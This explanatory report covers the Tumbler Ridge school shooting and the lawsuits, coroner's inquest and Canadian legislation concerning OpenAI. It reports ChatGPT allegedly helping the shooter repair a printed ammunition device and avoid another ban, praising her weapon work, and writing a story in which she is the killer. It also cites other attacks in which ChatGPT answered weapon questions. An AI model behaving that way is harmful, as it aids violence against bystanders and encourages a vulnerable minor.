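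A referral could easily have achieved little. Officers might have filed it, or visited, found her calm and left. Any hospital stay would probably have ended long before February. Earlier visits, time in hospital and the loss of the guns had not prevented the attack. Mother Jones quotes a Canadian commentator who blamed both the police and the mental-health services for failing the town. The coroner will have to consider those failures alongside OpenAI's at the inquest that JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) describes.

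David Eby, then premier, said after the Wall Street Journal's report that from the outside OpenAI seemed to have had the opportunity to prevent the deaths. That is reasonable if "opportunity" means a chance, not a likelihood. If, to use invented numbers, a referral had a one-in-four chance of leading police to do something substantial, and that had a one-in-two chance of stopping her, the referral would have had a one-in-eight chance of preventing the attack. On those numbers it would probably have failed, but a one-in-eight chance of saving eight people saves one life on average, and OpenAI could have provided that chance by making a phone call.

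### Florida, Las Vegas and Finland

Mother Jones describes three earlier attacks for which investigators or reporters have ChatGPT conversations or court papers to go on.

The timing is clearest in the Florida State University shooting of April 2025, in which two people died and six were injured. The accused man had earlier asked ChatGPT about school shooters and the student union. According to WCTV's comparison of the chats with the police timeline, ChatGPT told him how to make his gun ready to fire less than three minutes before he allegedly shot his first victim.

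By then he was armed and on campus, so that last answer can't have given him the intention. It could have made the shooting possible, if he didn't know how to operate the gun, or saved him a minute of looking it up. The case supports the claim that ChatGPT can make an attack easier, but is much weaker evidence on whether it changes what people want to do. OpenAI says it learned of the shooting in late April 2025, identified an account it believed to be the suspect's and gave the information to the police. That was about two months before its staff debated Van Rootselaar's account, so the company already had a recent example of a user accused of going from violent questions to killing people.

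In Las Vegas, a suicidal military veteran blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel on 1 January 2025. He was the only person who died. He had asked ChatGPT about using explosives and avoiding surveillance, and police dated the questions about explosives to the days before the blast. OpenAI said the chatbot had responded with public information and warned him against harmful or illegal acts. The case shows that an attacker can get both answers and warnings and still go ahead, but it doesn't show that the answers made the explosion worse.

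The Finnish case is closest to Tumbler Ridge in the length of ChatGPT use. In May 2025 a teenage boy stabbed three 14-year-old girls at his school, and all three survived. According to court documents that CNN reported, he had used ChatGPT for nearly four months to help him prepare. The Finnish authorities said he had made hundreds of queries, including research into methods of attack, hiding evidence and mass killings. These accounts describe what he asked, so they are better evidence of his persistence than of ChatGPT's influence. OpenAI hasn't commented publicly on the case.

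In these accounts, the gap between the chats and the violence ranges from minutes to months. A short gap makes it more plausible that an attacker used a particular answer. A long series of conversations allows more time for the person to change, but other things in their life could also have caused that change. Van Rootselaar's case includes both months of violent writing and a conversation on the day of the attack.

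None of these accounts describes ChatGPT proposing the attack. The three cases are a small sample, and an unrepresentative one because they came to light only after somebody was violent. Users who asked similar questions but then lost interest, or were discouraged by a refusal, don't appear in court papers.

### The reply that the information was already public

In its statement about Las Vegas, OpenAI argued that a chatbot adds little if a person could have found the same facts with a search engine. Companies can say this about almost any dangerous answer, and it is a good argument for many of the facts in these cases. Anyone can learn from a manual how to operate a gun, and newspapers publish the times of past school shootings.

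The argument that the information was already public is weaker when the chatbot combines facts or solves a problem for the user. Ringrose complained that people can now get a plan they couldn't have assembled themselves, and each fact in such a plan might be on a public website. Van Rootselaar's printed device is a better example. No website could have answered her particular question before she described the problem. A hobbyists' forum might have worked it out for her, but asking there would have taken longer, and a stranger might have wondered why she wanted to know.

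The argument that she could have found the information elsewhere doesn't address the claim that ChatGPT encouraged her. ChatGPT called her handiwork cute and wrote a story in which she was the killer, which a manual can't do. To defend those replies in the same way, OpenAI would have to argue that she could have got encouragement elsewhere too. That may well be true, since she had Bryant and a forum where people enjoyed footage of real deaths.

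But other members of a forum can report what they see, and Bryant could have called the police at any time. Only OpenAI was in a position to notice what happened in the shooter's private conversations with ChatGPT. If the chatbot was another source of encouragement for her, the company could read everything it said.

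## Can OpenAI be held liable in court?

No court has yet decided whether OpenAI is legally responsible for any part of the attack. The survivors, bereaved families and provincial government suing the company make two broad complaints: OpenAI kept quiet about a user who had alarmed some of its staff, and ChatGPT's replies themselves caused harm. The complaint about the replies may get further, because American courts are generally slower to impose liability for a failure to act than for a harmful act, even though the silence is easier to condemn.

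### The lawsuits so far

Maya Gebala's mother, Cia Edmonds, sued first, filing a claim for her daughter on 9 March in the Supreme Court of British Columbia, the province's main trial court. According to CBC News' *Family of Tumbler Ridge shooting victim suing OpenAI*, she alleged that OpenAI knew specifically that the shooter was making long-term plans for a mass killing and did nothing about it. She also alleged that OpenAI designed ChatGPT in a way that risked making users psychologically and socially dependent on it.

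Seven weeks later, on 29 April, the family also sued in California. The wounded 12-year-old and her mother brought one of seven separate suits that families filed against OpenAI and Sam Altman in federal court in San Francisco, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Sued by Families of Canada School Shooting Victims* (2026). The claims include negligence, wrongful death and aiding and abetting a mass shooting, and each family asked for a jury, according to Knight's *Seven Tumbler Ridge families file lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). Michigan Public reported that the families also accused OpenAI of supplying a dangerously defective product. It is unclear whether the Gebalas have since dropped the British Columbia claim.

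The two sides also tried mediation, in which a neutral person helps them negotiate a settlement, but it failed. In The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026), David Eby, then premier, accused OpenAI of walking away from the talks, called that inexcusable and disgraceful, and blamed the company for the next round of lawsuits. He was not impartial, since he also promised the plaintiffs his government's full support and said the province intended to join the litigation. Mediation is normally confidential, so outsiders can't tell what OpenAI offered or refused.

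Thirty more plaintiffs sued in the same California court at the start of September, bringing the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The new plaintiffs include pupils and teachers who witnessed the shooting. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (2026) reports that they want all of OpenAI's internal documents on its decision not to inform the police. They also want punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant.

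Under a 1989 California Supreme Court decision, witnesses who suffer only emotional harm from seeing someone else hurt usually cannot recover damages unless they are closely related to the victim. Pupils and teachers who were in danger themselves have a better claim.

British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman on 21 September, also in the San Francisco federal court. The province had already hired law firms in Vancouver and California (Government of British Columbia, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), relaying a Guardian report, says the province wants OpenAI to help pay for the recovery, including a replacement school and mental-health care. The province also wants the court to order the company to change how it handles conversations that could lead to violence.

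The province may struggle to recover all of that money. American courts often refuse to let governments recover the cost of ordinary public services from wrongdoers. In 1983 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled that Flagstaff, Arizona, could not recover the cost of an evacuation after railway tank cars derailed. British Columbia could argue that replacing a school is not an ordinary public service, or rely on its own statute for recovering health-care costs from wrongdoers.

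Judge Corley's December order is titled *In re Tumbler Ridge Shooting Litigation*, according to Refusenik's *Federal Judge Forces OpenAI to Reveal Massacre Chatbot Records* (2026). That name suggests that the court is managing the suits together. OpenAI has asked the court to end them on two grounds. In September it argued that they belong in British Columbia, and in the motion that TechCrunch reported on 7 December it argued that the claims fail in law. As of 8 December, no ruling on either request had been reported.

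### Why silence is hard to punish

A plaintiff in a negligence case must prove that the defendant owed her a duty to take reasonable care, that it failed to do so, that this failure caused her injury, and that she suffered a loss the law compensates. OpenAI's motion argues that it owed no such duty. If Corley agrees, the families will lose this part of the case before a jury hears how the company's leaders made their decision.

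In California, people usually have no legal duty to control a dangerous person or warn others about him. The main exception applies when the defendant has a special relationship with the dangerous person or the victim. The best-known example is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1976.

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman when she came back from Brazil. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have found out that she was Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They held him briefly, thought he seemed rational and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and two months later he killed her.

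Her parents sued, and the court ruled that the therapists could owe her a duty to protect her. Under the ruling, if a therapist concludes, or by the standards of the profession should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person, for example by warning them or calling the police. California's legislature narrowed the rule in 1985, and a therapist is now liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim.

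OpenAI says it has no such "special duty to warn", according to TechCrunch's report, which Bot Mutiny relays. It contrasts itself with a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person. The contrast raises the questions of what OpenAI knew, what its relationship with Van Rootselaar was, and whether anyone could have identified her victims.

### What OpenAI knew

The plaintiffs have a good case on what OpenAI knew. Its staff had read several days of writing about gun violence, and some of them wanted to call the police. Bond reports that the April complaint for Maya Gebala also alleges that the automated system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". The word "planning" looks damaging because OpenAI later said it had found no credible and imminent planning. But if the phrase is a category name in the software, it may cover anything from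 a violent story to a real plan.

OpenAI is using a similar defence in a suit over the shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company argues it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. That argument is easier to accept in Florida, where OpenAI says it identified the suspect's account only after the attack, than in the Tumbler Ridge case, where the company had debated calling the police eight months before the shooting.

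Even so, Poddar told his psychologist that he meant to kill a particular woman, and the psychologist believed him. No published message shows Van Rootselaar telling ChatGPT in June 2025 that she would carry out an attack. The *Tarasoff* rule also covers dangers that a competent therapist should have recognised, but judges have no settled professional standard for people who review chatbot conversations. The plaintiffs would probably have threat-assessment specialists explain what a competent reviewer would have done, and OpenAI would reply that its reviewers do a different job.

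### Whether OpenAI had a special relationship with her

*Tarasoff* itself contains OpenAI's best argument about the relationship. The campus police had questioned Poddar and knew about the threat, but the court decided that knowing about it did not oblige them to warn Tarasoff, because they had no special relationship with her or with Poddar.

A therapist examines and diagnoses a patient, and can start the process of involuntary hospitalization. OpenAI's reviewers never spoke to Van Rootselaar, had no access to her medical records and could only close her account. After closing it, they believed the relationship was over. OpenAI also has hundreds of millions of users, and a court that found it had a special relationship with one of them would have trouble explaining why it didn't have one with all the others.

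The plaintiffs can reply that California's courts have found special relationships well beyond therapy. In 2018 the state's Supreme Court held that universities have one with their students in class. A student at the University of California, Los Angeles, had stabbed a classmate in a chemistry laboratory after the university learned of his delusions. The judges looked for a relationship in which one party depends on the other and the other has some control. Van Rootselaar appears to have confided in ChatGPT, and Corley described her in the December order as someone "who identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues", CP24 reports. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT recommended professional help more than 500 times, which suggests that her distress came up often.

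OpenAI had less control over Van Rootselaar than a university has over its students, which weakens that comparison. A university can remove a violent student from the laboratory where his classmates work, but OpenAI could only remove Van Rootselaar from ChatGPT. The 2018 case also concerned the university's duty to the student who was stabbed, but OpenAI had no known relationship with the children at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School. The plaintiffs therefore have to rely entirely on its relationship with the shooter.

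The plaintiffs have a better argument on confidentiality. The judges in *Tarasoff* weighed patients' trust in their therapists, which can save lives, against the safety of other people, and still required therapists to act. OpenAI has no comparable professional duty of secrecy, and its policy already allows it to refer users to the police. But a mistaken rule for ChatGPT could send the police after thousands of harmless users, far more than the few dozen patients at each practice affected by a mistaken rule for therapists. California judges may consider such consequences when deciding whether to limit a duty.

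### Whether the victims were identifiable

The requirement of an identifiable victim is the hardest for the plaintiffs to meet. In a case decided in 1980, a young offender had said that he would kill a child in his neighbourhood if released. Alameda County released him to his mother's custody, and within a day he killed a five-year-old boy. The California Supreme Court ruled that the county had no duty to warn the police or local parents, because he had threatened a large and indefinite group.

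According to Follman, the request that led to Van Rootselaar's ban was about a shopping mall. She raised the idea of attacking her old school seven months later, in a message to Bryant. None of the published conversations from June 2025 identifies the people she went on to kill, so OpenAI had no particular person to warn.

The families could argue that OpenAI didn't need to know a victim's name, because they blame it for failing to tell the police about the shooter. Officers who knew who she was could have visited her or opposed the return of the guns without knowing whom she would attack. The argument is sensible, and it fits this case better than the Alameda one, where the authorities already had the offender in custody. But to accept it, a federal judge would have to go further than California's highest court has. In a case like this, federal judges apply state law as they think the state's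 own courts would. If Corley follows the existing decisions closely, OpenAI will probably win on the duty to warn.

### When a company adds to the danger

The plaintiffs don't need a special relationship if OpenAI itself made the danger worse. In 1970 a Los Angeles radio station offered prizes to the first listeners to find a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers raced after him and forced another driver off the road, killing him. The station argued that it had no duty to control its listeners. The California Supreme Court ruled against the station in 1975 because its contest had created the danger.

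ChatGPT's replies are OpenAI's conduct in a way that the shooter's decisions are not. If ChatGPT helped Van Rootselaar fix an ammunition device or taught her how to avoid another ban, the plaintiffs can argue that OpenAI increased the risk to other people, even if the company had no duty to call the police.

OpenAI can cite decisions that protect speech. In 1988 a California appeal court rejected a suit against Ozzy Osbourne and his record company by the parents of a 19-year-old who shot himself after listening to Osbourne's songs. The court relied on constitutional protection of free speech and found that the death wasn't a foreseeable result of the music. The comparison with ChatGPT is much weaker because it wrote its replies for one person, after she had told it about herself, while Osbourne recorded the same songs for everyone.

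Internet companies often rely on another protection, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally prevents courts from treating them as the publisher of something another person wrote, such as a user's post on a forum. The law fits ChatGPT's answers poorly because OpenAI's own system generated them.

Even if OpenAI had a duty of care over ChatGPT's replies, the plaintiffs would have to show that it failed to take reasonable care. No large chatbot refuses every dangerous request, and OpenAI's 1,800 refusals are useful evidence on whether its care was reasonable. The plaintiffs will probably concentrate on answers that reasonable safeguards should have stopped, particularly those ChatGPT gave after refusing nearly the same request.

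### Was ChatGPT a defective product?

A product-liability claim focuses on ChatGPT's design rather than OpenAI's behaviour. *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Role In Canada School Shooting* (Field, 2026) reports that the April plaintiffs call that design inherently dangerous. In California, the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was careful, and bystanders who never used the product can sue.

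Plaintiffs can prove a design defect by showing either that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or that its design caused the injury. In the second case, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. OpenAI would then be under pressure to explain what users gained from features such as constant praise and offers of further help, and why it couldn't have provided those benefits with less risk.

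One of OpenAI's own arguments could help the plaintiffs. The company cites Van Rootselaar's complaint about newer versions of ChatGPT to show that they didn't make violent content easier to get. If those versions were safer, then a safer design was possible, and the plaintiffs can ask why OpenAI didn't introduce it sooner. Its researchers may not have worked out how to build it yet, which would be a reasonable defence for the summer of 2025 but a weaker one for later failures.

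The court must first treat ChatGPT as a product. In 1991 the federal appeals court for the region ruled against two people who had eaten poisonous mushrooms after relying on a published guide. It held that the ideas in a book are not a product for this purpose, but it distinguished them from the technical charts that pilots use, which it compared to a compass. A chatbot's stories resemble the contents of a book, while its help with a faulty part is closer to a technical tool.

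A more recent decision helps the plaintiffs. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product claims against Character.AI, the maker of a companion chatbot that her 14-year-old son had used before he killed himself. The judge distinguished the app's design from the ideas it expressed, and she declined at that early stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Corley doesn't have to follow that decision, which concerned the death of a user rather than harm a user did to others.

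A manufacturer can also be liable under product law for failure to warn, which is different from failing to call the police. It must tell users about dangers that it knows or should know of and that they wouldn't recognise themselves. A warning would have been of little use here if only the shooter had read it. A warning to parents about what ChatGPT might do for a violent or suicidal teenager makes more sense, but the plaintiffs would have to show that Van Rootselaar's mother would have seen it and acted on it.

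### Aiding and abetting

The aiding and abetting claim is one of the hardest to prove. In California, a defendant is liable for aiding and abetting only if it knew that someone was committing a wrong or about to commit one, and gave substantial help or encouragement, so carelessness isn't enough.

The dates make this difficult. OpenAI's employees knew about the first account in June 2025 and then closed it. The reported help with the printed device came in September, when, according to the company, nobody there knew that Van Rootselaar had another account. The plaintiffs could try to prove that staff had seen the second account, or argue that a company knows whatever its software has processed. If a court accepted the second argument, every company that runs a chatbot would be treated as knowing what is in all of its chatbot's conversations.

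The US Supreme Court took a narrow view of aiding and abetting in 2023. Relatives of a man killed by an Islamic State gunman in an Istanbul nightclub had sued Twitter, Facebook and Google because the group used their services. The court unanimously rejected the claim under a federal anti-terrorism law, finding that the companies had treated the group much like any other user and had not consciously taken part in the attack. That law isn't at issue here, but its rules on assistance come from similar principles. The plaintiffs can draw a good distinction, though, because those companies carried and recommended other people's material, while ChatGPT wrote its own replies.

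The head of a company isn't responsible for everything its employees do, so to hold Altman personally liable, the plaintiffs have to show that he took part. According to Bot Mutiny, British Columbia alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled staff who recommended contacting the police, and cites whistleblowers who spoke to The Wall Street Journal. The Journal's February article attributed the decision to unnamed leaders. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* also reports that the province accuses the company's leadership. The internal documents that the September plaintiffs want could show whether Altman was involved.

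### Proving that OpenAI caused the deaths

To hold OpenAI liable, a civil jury must find it more likely than not that the company's conduct was a substantial cause of the harm. That is much easier to meet than the criminal standard, but it could still defeat the claim that OpenAI should have alerted the police. Suppose again that a referral in June 2025 had a one-in-eight chance of preventing the attack. The victims would probably have died anyway, and California's courts have generally refused to award damages for the loss of such a chance.

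Families who rely on ChatGPT's replies would have to link a particular reply to the attack, for example by proving that Van Rootselaar used the device ChatGPT had helped her repair. A jury could find that ChatGPT was a substantial cause alongside others, even if she already wanted to kill people. Her crime doesn't automatically protect OpenAI either. If the risk of violence by a user is what made the company's conduct careless, her violence doesn't break the legal connection between that conduct and the harm.

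Plaintiffs who win might also receive less than the headlines suggest. In California, a jury can divide the blame among everyone who contributed, and each defendant pays only its own share of the damages for pain, grief and similar losses. OpenAI would almost certainly blame the shooter and Bryant, and perhaps the RCMP. If jurors assigned OpenAI 10 per cent of the blame, it would owe a tenth of those damages, but it could still have to pay all of a plaintiff's medical bills and other financial losses.

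### California or British Columbia?

Corley may never have to answer these questions, because OpenAI also wants the cases heard in Canada. In September it filed dozens of motions under a rule called *forum non conveniens*, which lets a judge dismiss a case that another country's courts are better placed to hear. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) quotes the company's argument that the shooting involves British Columbia's policing, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. OpenAI added that the witnesses and records are in the province, where a court could more easily compel people to give evidence.

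This is a serious argument. In 1981 the US Supreme Court let a judge dismiss a suit over a plane crash in Scotland that had killed Scottish passengers, although American companies had made the aircraft and its propeller. The Court said that a foreign plaintiff's choice of an American court deserves less weight than an American plaintiff's, and that a judge shouldn't normally keep a case just because the law abroad is less generous to plaintiffs. British Columbia's courts are plainly capable of trying this case.

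Where the important witnesses are depends on which part of the story is in dispute. A jury needs officers from British Columbia to decide what the police would have done with a referral. But the employees and messages that could explain why the police never received one are OpenAI's, as is the evidence about how ChatGPT worked, and the company has its headquarters in San Francisco. OpenAI says British Columbia's interest "far outweighs" California's general interest in regulating companies based there, but in 2011 the federal appeals court gave real weight to that sort of interest when it revived a suit by Peruvian villagers against a Los Angeles oil company. A Californian environmental group was also a plaintiff in that case, which made it easier to argue for keeping the suit in California.

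Three days after Weichel's report, British Columbia filed its own suit in California. OpenAI had told the court that the province had a strong interest in hearing these cases at home, and the filing makes that argument much less persuasive. It doesn't settle where the cases should be heard, because a judge must also consider the convenience of the witnesses.

Money probably explains part of each side's preference about where the case is heard. In 1978 the Supreme Court of Canada capped damages for pain and suffering at C$100,000, which inflation has since raised to well over C$400,000. California has no general cap. British Columbia's wrongful death law has traditionally compensated relatives for financial losses but not for grief, so the parents of a dead child may receive very little. American juries can also award far larger punitive damages. A California judge could still apply some of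 British Columbia's rules, which would reduce the difference.

Canadian law might favour the plaintiffs in other ways. The Supreme Court of Canada has held that a bar that serves a customer too much alcohol can owe a duty to the people he may injure on the road, while California has largely abolished that liability by statute. A Canadian judge could see OpenAI the same way, as a business that profits from serving someone it ought to know is dangerous. In British Columbia, a plaintiff who was not at fault can also generally collect the whole award from any one of the parties who were. So if OpenAI succeeds in having the case heard in Canada, it may face smaller awards but have a harder time arguing that it owed the victims no duty.

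### The ruling on the chat logs

The dispute over secrecy grew out of the dispute over where the lawsuits should be heard. The papers OpenAI wanted to keep sealed included the plaintiffs' amended complaints and their briefs arguing to stay in California, both of which quoted the chat logs. The public normally has a right to read filings in American federal courts, and a party that wants them sealed has to give specific reasons strong enough to outweigh that right.

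OpenAI gave three reasons for its sealing request, and Corley found none of them sufficient in her order of 3 December. One was the RCMP's investigation, but according to CP24, she noted that the police hadn't asked her to seal anything and that the province opposed doing so. Another was British Columbia's privacy law, but she dismissed OpenAI's mention of it as a "vague reference". She wrote that the request had been pending for more than a month and that no person or institution in British Columbia had come forward to claim a privacy interest.

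OpenAI's remaining argument, which matters to far more people, concerns the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 American law that restricts when companies that carry or store electronic messages may disclose them. An email provider generally can't choose to disclose messages that one person has sent to another, but a ChatGPT user is writing to the company's own software. According to Bot Mutiny, Corley found that OpenAI hadn't shown either that the law applied to ChatGPT or that the company couldn't itself consent to disclosure.

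Corley allowed the parties to black out the guidance on weapons and references to third parties, whom the plaintiffs described as living people. She refused the plaintiffs' request to hide possible sexual content involving a minor because ChatGPT's alleged response to requests for violent sexual fantasies was a central issue in the case. That was a hard choice because it exposes a dead teenager's private writing, but the public could not properly judge the claim that ChatGPT failed a vulnerable minor without knowing how it responded to her requests. Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, had also asked to have the records unsealed, but Corley denied that request as unnecessary because she had already ordered the release.

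The strongest argument for sealing the chat logs concerned other ChatGPT users more than Van Rootselaar. They may confide less in ChatGPT if they expect a court to publish their words, and no lawyer represented them. OpenAI in effect argued for them, but it also had an obvious interest in hiding embarrassing replies, and it was quoting the logs in its own defence.

Lee (2026) concludes in *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* that chats are a company's records, that courts can use them as evidence, and that the company may disclose them at its sole discretion. She is right to warn users that their conversations can end up in court, but her last conclusion goes further than the ruling. Corley decided only that OpenAI had failed to prove its case for sealing these documents, not that the Stored Communications Act can never protect a conversation with a chatbot. Another company, or a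 living user, could still raise that argument.

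## What have Canadian authorities done?

The lawsuits are in California, but the police investigation, the coroner's inquest and the main attempt to write new rules for chatbots are in Canada. By early December 2026, Canadian authorities had not announced any criminal charges against OpenAI, and the federal government's bill was still before a parliamentary committee.

### The request to change the Criminal Code

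Attorney General Niki Sharma wrote to the federal government within a day of Follman's September article. According to paNOW, she wanted a "clearer pathway" for holding individuals and corporations accountable for what an AI system does. The province can't make that change itself because only Parliament can change Canada's criminal law. David Eby, who was campaigning in the provincial election, said charges should follow if the reporting was accurate.

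The federal AI minister, Evan Solomon, confirmed that he and Justice Minister Sean Fraser had received the letter. He called the article's account "horrifying". He had been pressing OpenAI about police referrals since February, but his office said he hadn't known of these conversations. That may not be his fault, because police don't normally show ministers the evidence in an open investigation.

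Fraser's office responded to the proposal by saying that the criminal law is already "technology-neutral" and applies to technology companies as it does to others, according to The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says* (2026). Four days later, Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that Parliament would deal with AI safety that session, but he said the government's work was independent of Sharma's request. It was unclear whether he meant a new bill or Bill C-34, the online safety bill his government had introduced in June.

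British Columbia continued its civil suit after the provincial election. In Ottawa, the debate in November and December was about Bill C-34, which doesn't amend the Criminal Code.

### Whose guilty mind?

Someone who encourages another person to commit a crime can be guilty of counselling it, even if the crime never happens. In 2005 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled on the case of a man who had emailed hundreds of people to sell them computer files, including bomb-making instructions and a way to generate credit card numbers. The court held that prosecutors must prove that the accused actively encouraged the crime and either intended it or knew of a substantial and unjustified risk that it would follow. It upheld his acquittals on the explosives charges and ordered a new trial only for counselling fraud.

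ChatGPT can't have a guilty mind in law because it isn't a person. Prosecutors would have to show that someone at OpenAI had one, and as far as the public knows, no employee wrote or approved the replies.

The Criminal Code has had special rules for organisations since 2004. Parliament wrote them after an explosion at the Westray coal mine in Nova Scotia killed 26 miners and nobody was convicted. For a crime that requires intent or knowledge, a company is guilty only through a senior officer, someone who helps set its policies or manages an important part of its business. The officer must intend at least partly to benefit the company, and must either commit the crime, direct staff to do the criminal act, or know that staff are committing it and fail to take all reasonable steps to stop them. "Staff" covers employees, agents and contractors, but not software, so the company might not be guilty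 on the last of these grounds even if an executive knew that ChatGPT was encouraging a killer.

Prosecutors have more flexibility with crimes of negligence, because they can add together what several employees did, then show that the senior officer in charge fell far below a reasonable standard of care. The obvious charge would be criminal negligence causing death, which requires a wanton or reckless disregard for other people's lives. A failure to act counts only if the law imposed a duty to act, so OpenAI's silence in June 2025 would be harder to prosecute than its design of ChatGPT. Prosecutors would also have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the company's conduct contributed significantly to the deaths.

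Michael Shapray, a Vancouver lawyer, told the Canadian Press that a reform could cover recklessness, wilful blindness, or knowledge that an AI program was capable of counselling an offence. Recklessness means seeing a risk and taking it anyway, as an executive would if he knew that ChatGPT was likely to encourage violent users and released it without a good reason. Wilful blindness means suspecting the truth and choosing not to ask, as he would if he suspected that a banned user had come back and told staff not to look. No public evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI did either.

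Canadian courts already accept both states of mind for many crimes. A reform would add to existing law if it treated a chatbot's replies as the company's own acts, so that an executive's recklessness about those replies could make the company guilty. Shapray's third possibility would go much further. Every maker of a general chatbot knows that its product can give a terrible answer, so that test would make careful companies guilty as well as careless ones.

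Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, thinks the Criminal Code needs no change. He told The Canadian Press that existing offences, together with C-34, would give police and prosecutors adequate tools, because the bill would put legal duties on AI companies. He has a good point about failures to act, since a statute could supply the duty that criminal negligence requires. But C-34 as introduced would not require companies to call the police, so it would help prosecutors more in a case about a chatbot's replies than in one about a company's failure to alert police, as in June 2025.

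Any amendment would come too late for this case, because Canada's constitution bars courts from convicting anyone of something that wasn't a crime when they did it. The charges Eby wanted would have to rest on the law as it stood before the attack.

### The police investigation

Sharma said the decision whether to pursue charges against OpenAI was up to the RCMP, not her. In British Columbia the police recommend charges, and prosecutors then decide whether a conviction is substantially likely and whether the public interest calls for a trial.

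The RCMP has said little about the chat logs beyond Staff Sergeant Kris Clark's statement that every company had complied with its requests for data. Clark was referring to the investigation into the shootings and did not indicate whether police were also examining OpenAI's conduct, which would be a separate inquiry. A case against the company would depend less on the chat logs than on what OpenAI's senior officers knew. Most of the evidence of that is in internal messages in San Francisco, and Canadian police would normally need help from the American authorities to compel OpenAI to hand them over.

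The force is also investigating events that involved its own officers, including the seizure and return of the family's guns. The coroner's inquest is the better place to examine those decisions.

### The inquest

The province's chief coroner, Jatinder Baidwan, ordered the inquest into all nine deaths, including the shooter's, in March 2026, six months before the public learned what ChatGPT had written. According to JURIST, he will examine AI's role in the events before the shooting, whether state systems failed, how the shooter got her weapons, and what mental-health care is available in remote and rural areas. The police investigation doesn't limit the inquest's scope.

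At an inquest in British Columbia, a coroner can summon witnesses and documents, and a jury of five to seven people hears the evidence in public. The jurors establish who died and how, when and where. They can make non-binding recommendations, but the law forbids them to find anyone legally responsible. The jury could find that OpenAI banned the shooter without telling the police, and recommend that companies report such users in future, but it couldn't find OpenAI negligent.

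A police officer or doctor may speak more openly to a jury that can't find him liable, though the lawsuits will still make OpenAI's lawyers cautious. A provincial summons has no force in California, so if OpenAI doesn't send the people who reviewed the account, the jury may hear much more about the local police than about the company.

Baidwan exempted the case from the backlog of inquests, but JURIST's report gives no start date. The backlog is severe. RCMP officers shot Jared Lowndes, an Indigenous man, in July 2021, and the inquest into his death was not due to start until 7 December 2026. The province announced that date only 19 days ahead, in BC Gov News' *Coroner’s inquest scheduled into death of Jared Lowndes* (2026), so the lack of a published date for Tumbler Ridge doesn't mean the hearing is far off.

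### Reporting under current law

Canadian law probably allowed, but did not require, OpenAI to report Van Rootselaar in June 2025. Under federal privacy law, a company can disclose someone's information without consent in an emergency that threatens a person's life. It can also go to the authorities if it has reasonable grounds to believe that someone is about to break the law. Internet companies must report child sexual abuse material when they learn of it, but Parliament has passed no similar law for threats of violence. JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026) calls it uncertain whether OpenAI had any duty to report.

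After the shooting, many people wanted a reporting law to close that gap. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, Taylor Owen of McGill University and Helen Hayes advised the government to start instead by reviving parts of the Online Harms Act, a social media bill that lapsed in January 2025, and extending it to chatbots that the public uses. They wanted to bring back the bill's main part, on the duties of online services, and a part on child sexual abuse material. Companies would have to assess the risks of their products, publish plans for reducing them and disclose their safety rules, and an independent regulator would enforce these duties.

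Under their plan, a company would report on itself to a regulator. They warned that putting police reporting first would raise constitutional and privacy concerns and neglect how companies design chatbots.

The obvious objection is that a published risk plan would not have required OpenAI to report the first account to police, even though its staff had already seen the shooter's messages. Owen and Hayes could reply that a regulator might have questioned OpenAI's referral threshold before June 2025. They could also point to the second account, where safer design could have changed ChatGPT's replies regardless of who was using it. A reporting duty would not have changed those replies if, as the company says, nobody at OpenAI knew whose account it was.

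### What Bill C-34 would require

The government reconvened its expert group on online safety from March to May, according to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, and introduced the bill on 10 June. OpenMedia's *The Safe Social Media Act needs major fixes* (2026) notes that the bill repeats much of the main part of the old Online Harms Act. The bill also has a separate division for chatbots, much as Owen and Hayes had wanted, and would create a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission.

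The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) contains the rules for chatbots. They would almost certainly cover ChatGPT, although the cabinet still has to set the number of users at which they apply. OpenAI would have to take adequate measures against the risk that ChatGPT communicates harmful content or encourages acts that could kill or seriously injure someone. If a user expressed suicidal thoughts or an intention to kill, ChatGPT would have to stop the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available to talk.

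That last duty is stricter than what OpenAI has described, because ChatGPT couldn't recommend a counsellor and then continue the story. The duty would have applied whenever Van Rootselaar raised suicide. It is less likely to have applied to her violent scenarios, because a user who asks for a hypothetical or for fiction hasn't expressed an intention to do anything.

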